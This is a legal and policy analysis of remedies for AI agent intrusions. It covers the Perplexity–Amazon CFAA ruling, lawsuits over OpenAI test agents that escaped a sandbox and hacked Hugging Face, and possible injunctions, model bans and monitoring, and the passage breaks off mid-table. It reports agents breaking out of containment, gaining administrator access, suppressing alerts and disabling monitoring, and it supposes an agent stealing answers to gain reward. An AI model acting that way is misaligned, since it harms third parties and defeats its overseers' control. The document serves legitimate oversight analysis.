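Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site but never contact Amazon's servers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity declined.

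Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502, California's hacking law. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 and suspended it for seven days, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Perplexity could not use AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, or use any account to let them in. It also had to delete customer data that its agent had collected from password-protected pages. Further stays kept the order from ever taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*

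On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction because it thought Amazon unlikely to win. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally "accessed" its computers, which means entering a computer system or a part of one. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The judges found that only the customer's browser, and not Perplexity's own machines, communicated with Amazon's computers. They also rejected the theory that Perplexity had entered those computers by using the Assistant as its tool, concluding that the customer had entered them with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access and the judges took that word to mean a person.

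Section 502 also covers causing access, but the judges thought that the customer, not Perplexity, had caused it. They were also concerned that, on Amazon's reading of the CFAA, customers who used the Assistant to shop might have been committing a crime. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon did no better on the rest of the four-part test. The judges found its evidence of irreparable harm weak. They considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm that customers would blame on the Assistant they had chosen, and Amazon offered only limited evidence of a risk to its security. On the public interest, they held that banning probably lawful conduct would reduce consumer choice and needlessly limit a new technology. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping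 Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the court in August to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The passage on the public interest should carry little weight in a hacking case, although AI developers will cite it. The judges turned to the public interest after deciding that Perplexity had probably broken no law. Their argument for leaving the technology alone doesn't apply if a court thinks a developer's tests probably break the law.

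### An agent that no customer directed

The judges limited their ruling to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon's site. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, as McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns developers not to treat the ruling as a safe harbour. Courts may reach a different result if an agent contacts another company's servers directly or acts more independently of its user.

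OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face. No customer had asked them for anything, and the attack began in OpenAI's own test environment rather than in a customer's browser. A court applying the Ninth Circuit's questions to these facts would probably find that OpenAI was the only user. Calling the agent a tool helps the victim here, because a tool must have a user and OpenAI could not point to anyone else.

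Still, the ruling only helps to settle who accessed the computer. The CFAA would still require intentional access, and while Perplexity's customers meant to visit Amazon, nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to visit Hugging Face. A court would also again resolve doubts about the statute in the defendant's favour. On the other hand, Hugging Face was hacked, and the judges contrasted shopping with the hacking that the Act exists to prevent.

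A case between these two would be harder. Suppose a customer asks an agent for something harmless, such as a table of medical prices, and the agent breaks into a database to get it. Treating the customer as the intruder would expose an ordinary user to the criminal liability that worried the Ninth Circuit. If the court treated the developer as the intruder instead, it would have to explain why the developer was the one using the agent when the customer gave the instructions. WSGR Data Advisor suggests that companies ask who ultimately controls what the tool does and which servers it contacts. When an agent chooses its own route to a goal, the answer is not obviously the customer or the developer.

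State courts will interpret section 502 for themselves, because the Ninth Circuit's reading of a California statute does not bind them. This matters for the suits over the Hugging Face attack because the plaintiffs filed in state court.

### The pending suits

On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST also accuses employees or officers of causing that access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The alleged conduct would violate section 502. LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices, and also claims that OpenAI acts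 unfairly by making others bear the costs of its unsafe decisions.

LASST was not hacked, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), when it allowed an association of doctors to sue an insurer under the same law after its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. LASST will have to show that it spent its resources on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

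The group asks for an injunction and no damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unlawful or unfair business practices generally. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. The requested wording might not achieve this, because it follows the statute closely and OpenAI could say that it never knowingly entered anybody's computer and so already complies.

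California's suit, filed in the same court on 16 November, asks for more. The state's Attorney General is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group, under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that groups of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

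The state wants abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Boone reports that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the money sought as damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties instead.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, it affects the remedy, because a judge who does not know how the tests work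 will struggle to write an order specific enough to enforce. The state can, however, use the lawsuit to demand the records.

Other plaintiffs have asked courts for much broader orders. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that they too rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Florida's attorney general had asked a court on 28 September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reports. Accounts of the LASST, California and Public Citizen suits, which run to mid-November, report no ruling on the requested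 orders.

### What environmental cases suggest

Many of the leading cases on when a judge should halt a dangerous activity come from environmental law. In Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo (1982), the Navy was training pilots near the Puerto Rican island of Vieques, and some of their bombs fell into the sea. Federal law treated this as a discharge of pollutants, which required a permit the Navy didn't have. The trial judge found no real damage to the water, so he ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue. The Supreme Court agreed that he could do this, because judges don't have to stop every activity that breaks a law unless Congress clearly requires it.

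Tests of how well a model can hack also serve the public, because a developer, and sometimes a government, can learn from them how dangerous the model is before people outside the company can use it. If a judge banned the tests, the developer might release the same model knowing less about it. Under Romero-Barcelo, a judge can instead let the tests continue and order the developer to make them safer. That seems better than a ban unless the developer cannot contain its agents at all.

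Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010) concerned the scope of an injunction. The US Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to plant genetically modified alfalfa without first completing a full environmental study. A judge cancelled the approval, banned almost all new planting nationwide, and barred the department from approving limited planting until it had finished the study. The Supreme Court overturned the ban because the department might have allowed planting only far enough from other fields to prevent the crops from mixing, and the farmers who sued had not shown that such planting would cause them irreparable harm. The Court also said a judge should not add an injunction if a less drastic remedy, such as cancelling the approval, is enough.

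A developer facing a broad ban would rely heavily on this case. It would argue that agents escaped from certain tests, so a judge should order it to make those tests safer and leave the rest of its work alone. The Supreme Court's rulings on injunctions do not strictly bind California judges applying California law, but those judges will also take seriously an argument that an order is broader than the harm.

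The closest precedent for California's nuisance claim concerns lead paint. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000, and other local governments joined the suit. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove lead hazards from homes in ten cities and counties. The companies or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for indoor use even though they knew it could harm children. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the public nuisance finding but limited the remedy to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not connect the companies' promotion to later houses. The trial judge then cut the sum to $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

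The case helps California in two ways. It shows that a company can create a public nuisance even when others bring the danger into people's homes, since the manufacturers had not applied the paint themselves. It also shows that courts can order companies to pay for removing the danger without waiting for each child to be poisoned. But the plaintiffs had to prove that the companies knew of the hazard, and reaching a settlement took 19 years.

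The lead paint was also still on the walls when the judge ordered its removal, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. California must therefore show that the danger lies in how OpenAI continues to test its agents, and that it threatens the public at large, not just a few companies. Courts in other states have refused to extend nuisance law to new products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because it thought legislators should handle such problems.

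If California succeeds, abatement could require OpenAI to follow new rules for its tests, pay into a fund, or both. California objects in its complaint that governments and businesses now pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. A fund modelled on the one in the lead-paint case could cover some of that expense. But it would do little to change the tests unless OpenAI expected to pay again after the next incident.

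### Three draft orders

Suppose a California judge decides that OpenAI's tests are probably unlawful and asks the lawyers for a draft order. They might propose "do not hack", "no cyber tests without verified isolation", or "no training of more capable models". The no-hacking order resembles LASST's request, and the training ban resembles what Public Citizen and Florida want. The outcomes in the last column are predictions from the precedents above, since no court has reviewed such an order.

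| Draft order | Specific enough? | How to check it | Cost to OpenAI | Likely result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hack | Barely, since it repeats the law | After a break-in, mostly from OpenAI's records | Almost none | Might survive, but hard to enforce |
| No cyber tests without verified isolation | Yes, if it defines both terms | Compare the list of tests with signed checks | Staff time and delayed tests | Good chance of surviving |
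| No training of more capable models | Only if it sets a measure of capability | Inspect training runs and test results | Possibly its position in the market | Poor, unless the evidence of wider danger is strong |

The no-hacking order is the easiest to justify, since nobody has a right to break into other people's computers. It would also change the least, because OpenAI's staff already believed that their agents were confined to a sandbox, and the order would not specify what they should do differently. A contempt finding would require proof that somebody had wilfully disobeyed. The order could also discourage OpenAI from searching its records, because each violation it found would be evidence against it.

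The isolation order needs to define a cyber test carefully, perhaps as any run in which staff remove a model's hacking filters or ask it to attack a computer. An engineer from outside the testing team could verify isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, including through any outside company's software connected to it, and sign a record of the result. The judge could also require a named person to watch the run with the power to stop it. That requirement might change current practice, because Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

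An order like this would probably have prevented some of the 2026 break-ins. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a simple attempt to connect to the internet would have revealed the contractor's mistake. OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out before they reached Hugging Face, and an engineer might have missed that route, particularly if it depended on a flaw nobody yet knew about. The order would not have covered the Medicare breach, since that agent was not taking a hacking test. To cover such cases, a judge would need to set separate conditions for agents that use the internet in their ordinary work, such as a limit on which sites they may contact.

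The isolation order should also be the most likely of the three to survive an appeal. It forbids only tests that nobody has checked, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue, as Monsanto did, that the order reaches far beyond the harm. The order would delay each test by a few hours, a burden that rivals outside the lawsuit would not face. But that delay is unlikely to count as grave harm under IT Corp., so the presumption in the state's favour would probably hold.

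The training ban would address a different danger, because OpenAI could obey it and still run the same hacking tests with the models it already has. The order would also need a way to measure "more capable". Test scores are one option, but a developer learns a model's scores only after at least some of the training. OpenAI could suffer enormous harm if its competitors kept training, which would rebut the IT Corp. presumption and require the judge to compare actual harms. Public Citizen's suit reduces this problem by naming five developers, but it leaves out developers abroad.

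Supporters of a ban would reply that they fear a much greater harm than a few hacked servers. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. If a judge accepted that forecast, no later order or payment could repair the harm, and the harm to OpenAI from a ban would look small by comparison. The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence. A judge would have to find the catastrophe likely enough to justify stopping an industry, even though experts disagree about how likely it is, and under Winter a federal judge could not act on a mere possibility. An appeals court would probably say that legislators should make that decision.

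Even the isolation order might not have changed OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in early July. An outside engineer who checked the sandbox that week might have approved it without knowing what another team had seen in May. To address this, the judge could also require the engineer to first read every unexplained report of agents reaching the internet and record why it is safe to continue.

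## Can a company be cut off from computing power or its own models?

A developer ordered by a judge to check its sandbox still has everything it needs to run the next test. A harsher remedy would take away some of what it needs. To run an agent, a company needs a trained model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers, and chips to run it on. Governments have cut companies off from essential supplies before, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone.

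An authority could restrict a developer's access to computing power, its use of a model, its sale of the model to others, or its right to keep the model. These powers come from various laws, most of them written for other purposes.

| Restriction | Who can impose it today | What would probably need a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The US Commerce Department, for foreign companies and for chips sent abroad | Cutting off an American company inside the United States |
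| Using a model, even internally | A court, through an injunction or corporate probation | A ban by a US agency without a lawsuit |
| Selling or releasing a model | The European Commission, within the EU; the Commerce Department, for foreign users | A ban by a US agency that covers American users |
| Keeping a model | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a court, if the company built it from unlawfully gathered data | Deletion of a lawfully trained model because of what it did later |

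The 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so a ban on using the models would have prevented it, but a ban on selling them would not have. Cutting off OpenAI's computing power would also have stopped the test, but it would have stopped the rest of the company's work too.

Suppliers can cut off a company without using any of these laws if their contracts allow it. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A federal judge declined to make Amazon restore the service, and Parler took about five weeks to return with another host. A leading AI developer would struggle to find a replacement that quickly, because few companies have enough chips. But cloud companies have little reason to cut off the largest developers, because Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft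 in OpenAI.

### ZTE and the loss of American parts

The closest precedent for cutting off an essential input involves ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that relied on American companies for an estimated quarter or more of its components. For about six years ZTE shipped American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and it hid the trade from investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accept criminal and civil penalties of $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department suspended $300 million of that sum, along with a seven-year denial order that would forbid anyone to supply ZTE with American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. Both would take effect if ZTE broke the agreement.

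ZTE had also promised to discipline the staff involved. It dismissed four senior employees and told the department that it had reprimanded 35 others and cut their bonuses, or soon would. In March 2018 it admitted that it had not done so. ZTE made one of its false statements in July 2017, when it already knew that a breach could cut it off from its American suppliers.

The Commerce Department activated the denial order on 15 April 2018. ZTE could no longer buy the American processors for its phones or the optical parts for its network equipment, and it had no ready substitutes. On 9 May it announced that its main operating activities had ceased.

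Four days later President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. He soon linked the matter to the trade deal the two countries were negotiating. In June the Commerce Department announced a deal to replace the ban. ZTE would pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules again. It had to replace its entire board and senior leadership within 30 days. It also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by and answerable to the department, to work inside the company for ten years. The department suspended the ban again, this time for ten years.

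The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final version. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it.

The suspended ban had not made ZTE honest. Once the ban took effect, the department got ZTE to accept a new board and an inside team within two months, which the earlier penalties had not achieved. But the ban was so severe that the government could not easily keep it in place. ZTE employed about 75,000 people, and the ban also hurt its American suppliers. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts company that earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost roughly a third of its stock-market value in a day. Once the president tied the ban to trade talks, its length no longer depended only on ZTE's reforms. Another large company could reasonably conclude that the government would relent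 before letting it fail.

The Commerce Department could not simply do the same to OpenAI. Export law covers goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, but an American developer can buy and run its chips at home. A denial order could disrupt its data centres abroad but would not affect most of its computing power. Congress would have to create a similar domestic authority. Political pressure to relent would probably also be stronger, since the company would be American and some of its customers would be government agencies.

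### When Anthropic switched off two models

The Commerce Department has used export law to restrict access to particular models. On 12 June 2026, the government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had limited access to the more capable Mythos because of fears about hacking. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

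American users also lost access, although the directive did not mention them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, explains that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The directive also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. The directive therefore restricted some use inside the company, which few other existing powers do.

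The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the directive. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in Fable had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said the directive had not specified the government's national security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

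The government first let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

The episode shows how quickly the US government can take a model away from the public. But the controls were a flawed way to reform a company, because nobody had first established that Anthropic had broken a law, and the directive left the company to work out what it had done wrong. ZTE, by contrast, knew which promise it had broken. The controls also did nothing about the agents that developers were already running in their own tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable.

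### Deleting a model

The FTC has the most experience making companies destroy models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to use facial recognition only if users switched it on, but had switched it on by default for most of them. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and had used some customers' photos to develop its own facial recognition technology. Everalbum paid no fine, but agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

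WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted similar terms in March 2022. The government alleged that their weight-loss app had collected information from children under 13 without properly informing parents or getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built from it.

Deletion suits these cases because the violation helped to create the model. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of what it had gained from them, since a facial recognition model still works after its training data is deleted. Deleting the model put the company roughly where it would have been if it had obeyed the law. Everalbum could build another model from photos that people had agreed to share.

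The developer of a model that breaks into somebody's computer may have trained it lawfully, in which case deleting the model would not take away anything the developer had wrongly obtained. The developer would also still have the data, methods and staff to train a similar model, which might behave the same way. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had removed the model's hacking filters and put it in a sandbox with a way out. Deleting the model would not have corrected either decision, and it would have made the attack harder to investigate, because researchers could no longer have run the model to find out why it acted that way.

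Deleting a model could make sense if the break-in had improved it. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful runs. Suppose an agent stole the answers to an exercise from another company's server, and the developer's software then rewarded it for solving the exercise. The resulting model would partly be a product of the intrusion. A court could order the developer to return to a copy saved before that run, which would cost much less than training a new model from scratch.

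A court might also place a model in someone's custody instead of having it destroyed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest that a court could "arrest" an agent's core software, much as maritime courts seize ships whose owners are hard to reach. Their main concern is agents with no identifiable owner, which was not a problem in 2026. But custody would preserve the evidence and let the court return the model later. The court would have to make sure the developer had not kept another copy.

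The FTC has also banned a company from using a technology for a particular purpose. Between 2012 and 2020 the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It also agreed to delete the images it had gathered and any models developed from them.

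The Rite Aid ban is a better model than Everalbum's deletion order for agents that escape from tests, because it addressed how the company used a system. An equivalent order could forbid a developer for a year from running hacking tests with a model's filters removed, but let it keep selling the model with the filters on. Rite Aid's case is weak evidence of whether such a ban would change a company's behaviour, because the chain had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement and closed its last shops in 2025. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, so their cases don't show how far a court would let the FTC go against a company that resisted.

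### Losing the government as a customer

An authority can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was in charge of the well, agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to crimes including manslaughter. Later that month the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP and many of its subsidiaries from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". The suspension let BP complete its existing contracts but also barred it from obtaining new drilling leases in federal waters.

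BP was one of the US military's largest fuel suppliers and a major producer of oil in the Gulf. It sued the EPA in August 2013, and the British government supported it in court. In March 2014 they settled. BP dropped its suit, and the EPA lifted the exclusion in return for a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and the way the company was run. BP had to pay for an EPA-approved independent auditor to report on its compliance every year, and the EPA could take action if BP broke the terms. Within a week BP was again bidding for leases in the Gulf.

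BP's exclusion lasted more than five times as long as the ban on ZTE, probably because it did much less damage. BP continued to operate, so the government could wait. The exclusion gave BP a reason to accept outside checks, but its guilty plea also brought in outsiders to supervise its reforms, and it is hard to tell which had more effect.

Federal contracting rules already let an agency exclude a company, including an AI developer, from government contracts without a conviction if the agency has good evidence of serious misconduct that makes the company an irresponsible supplier. The rules permit this to protect the government, not to punish the company. An agency could reasonably argue that it should not buy agents from a developer that cannot contain them, and it could name the improvements that would end the exclusion.

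Losing government contracts would hurt most AI developers less than it hurt BP. In 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, a small sum compared with what the leading developers earn from businesses and consumers. A government can also misuse its power to exclude suppliers. In March 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the government's access to its models, Axios reports. That dispute did not concern a break-in. If companies think the government excludes suppliers over unrelated disputes, the threat of exclusion gives them less reason to improve their tests.

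### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has broader powers over models than any US agency. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

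The Commission can also accept a developer's commitments to reduce a risk and make them binding, which may be the most useful power for changing how companies test agents. If the Commission withdrew a model from sale, Europeans would lose access to it, but the developer could continue testing it in California. A binding commitment to check every sandbox could apply wherever the developer ran its tests, and the developer would have a reason to make it in order to keep its European customers.

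In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

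Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before a company puts it on the market. In October, lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the break-ins at all, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The break-ins happened during tests, so the companies can argue that legislators chose not to regulate testing until there was a product.

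The Commission can reasonably reply that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it excluded everything that happened in tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plan think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's argument would be strongest if the developer was already selling the model in the EU when it ran the test. If the model had not yet gone on sale, the wording of the exemption favours the company.

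The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. This definition seems to depend on what the company was trying to do, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to keep their tests in simulated environments. It would be odd, though, for a careless company to escape the Act because it had not meant its agents to reach the real world.

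### Three proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed powers that would fill some of these gaps. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

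The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. That version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for new language on containing models. Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

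Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the testing. Licensing gives the government a stronger position than a power to block releases, because a developer cannot release the model while officials are still deciding. But a release licence does not control what the developer does with the model beforehand, so OpenAI could have run its July hacking tests without applying for one.

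The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to addressing the problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. Computing power is one of the main inputs, so a US agency could use this power to restrict it domestically.

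Even the SAFE AI Act might miss a case like Hugging Face. Companies test a model's hacking ability partly to decide whether to deploy it, so a company could argue that such a test comes before internal deployment. The final text would need to say whether running an agent in a sandbox counts as internal deployment. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to begin, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI development.

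The SAFE AI Act would allow an emergency order when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic has privately suggested a narrower power to lawmakers. Its draft, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

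None of the documented break-ins did nearly that much harm. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the next one might imminently do so. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had recently been subject to one it considered arbitrary. But such a threshold would make the power nearly useless against a developer whose agents kept breaking into small companies. A temporary ban on unchecked tests is much less drastic than blocking a model, so legislators could reasonably allow it on weaker evidence.

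### Costs and evasion

Much of the harm from a broad cut-off would fall on customers. Those who had started using Fable lost it on a Friday evening without warning, and a hospital or bank that had built its systems around a model could suffer more than the developer. An authority could give customers time to switch, but if the model is too dangerous to run, the delay would prolong the danger. Restricting only the developer's tests avoids this problem, because customers do not depend on them.

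Cutting off a model would also deprive defenders of it. A model that can find a way into a network can help the network's owner find and repair the same weakness. The government restored Mythos to selected American organisations before everyone else. An authority could make similar exceptions, though each would leave the model running somewhere.

A ban on one developer would send its customers to rivals. That makes the threat a stronger deterrent, but the switch would do little for safety if the rivals have the same problem, as the 2026 disclosures suggest they do. Rules that apply to every developer would be fairer, but they could still favour companies abroad. The concern about helping competitors is strongest for limits on computing power, which could set a company back by months, and weakest for a short pause in one kind of test.

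ZTE's case suggests how to threaten a ban without giving companies another reason to stop searching their own records. The Commerce Department first accepted a settlement for ZTE's illegal shipments, then activated the ban because ZTE had lied about its reforms. A similar agreement with an AI developer could suspend a ban on high-risk tests and activate it only if the company hid an incident or skipped a required check. The company would then be safer reporting a break-in than concealing it. The ban would also have to be small enough that the government would be willing to use it.

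The hardest problem may be checking whether a company is still running a banned model internally, since employees can copy the file and start an agent without anybody outside noticing. A ban on selling the model is much easier to check, because anyone can try to buy access. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using, but usually not what its agents are doing with them. To enforce a ban on internal use, an authority would need access to the company's records of its runs, and probably somebody inside the company who could tell whether those records were complete.

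## Do court-appointed monitors change how companies work?

A monitor can read a company's internal records, question its staff and visit its sites over several years. Carnival, Volkswagen and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) each had one after a criminal conviction. Volkswagen completed its term. Carnival's cruise line Princess twice admitted violating the conditions of its probation, and the judge who supervised PG&E concluded that he had failed to reform the company.

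### How probation and monitoring work

A federal judge can put a convicted company on probation, for up to five years if the crime was a felony. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3563, the company must not commit another crime while on probation. The judge can add any condition that is reasonably related to the offence and the aims of sentencing and takes away no more liberty or property than those aims require.

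Judges must consider the federal sentencing guidelines but need not follow them. Chapter 8, which covers organisations, recommends probation if a company with at least 50 employees has no effective compliance programme at sentencing, or if probation is needed to make another offence less likely. The judge can require the company to write such a programme and report on its progress. A probation officer or experts hired by the court can also examine the company's records and question its staff, sometimes without notice. The company pays for the experts.

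Probation requires a conviction, so a judge could impose it on OpenAI only if the company pleaded guilty or prosecutors overcame the problem of intent at trial. Prosecutors can also negotiate for a monitor as part of a plea deal or an agreement not to pursue charges. The two kinds of monitor answer to different people:

| | Imposed by a judge | Agreed with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the monitor | The judge, often from names that others suggest | Prosecutors, usually from the company's candidates |
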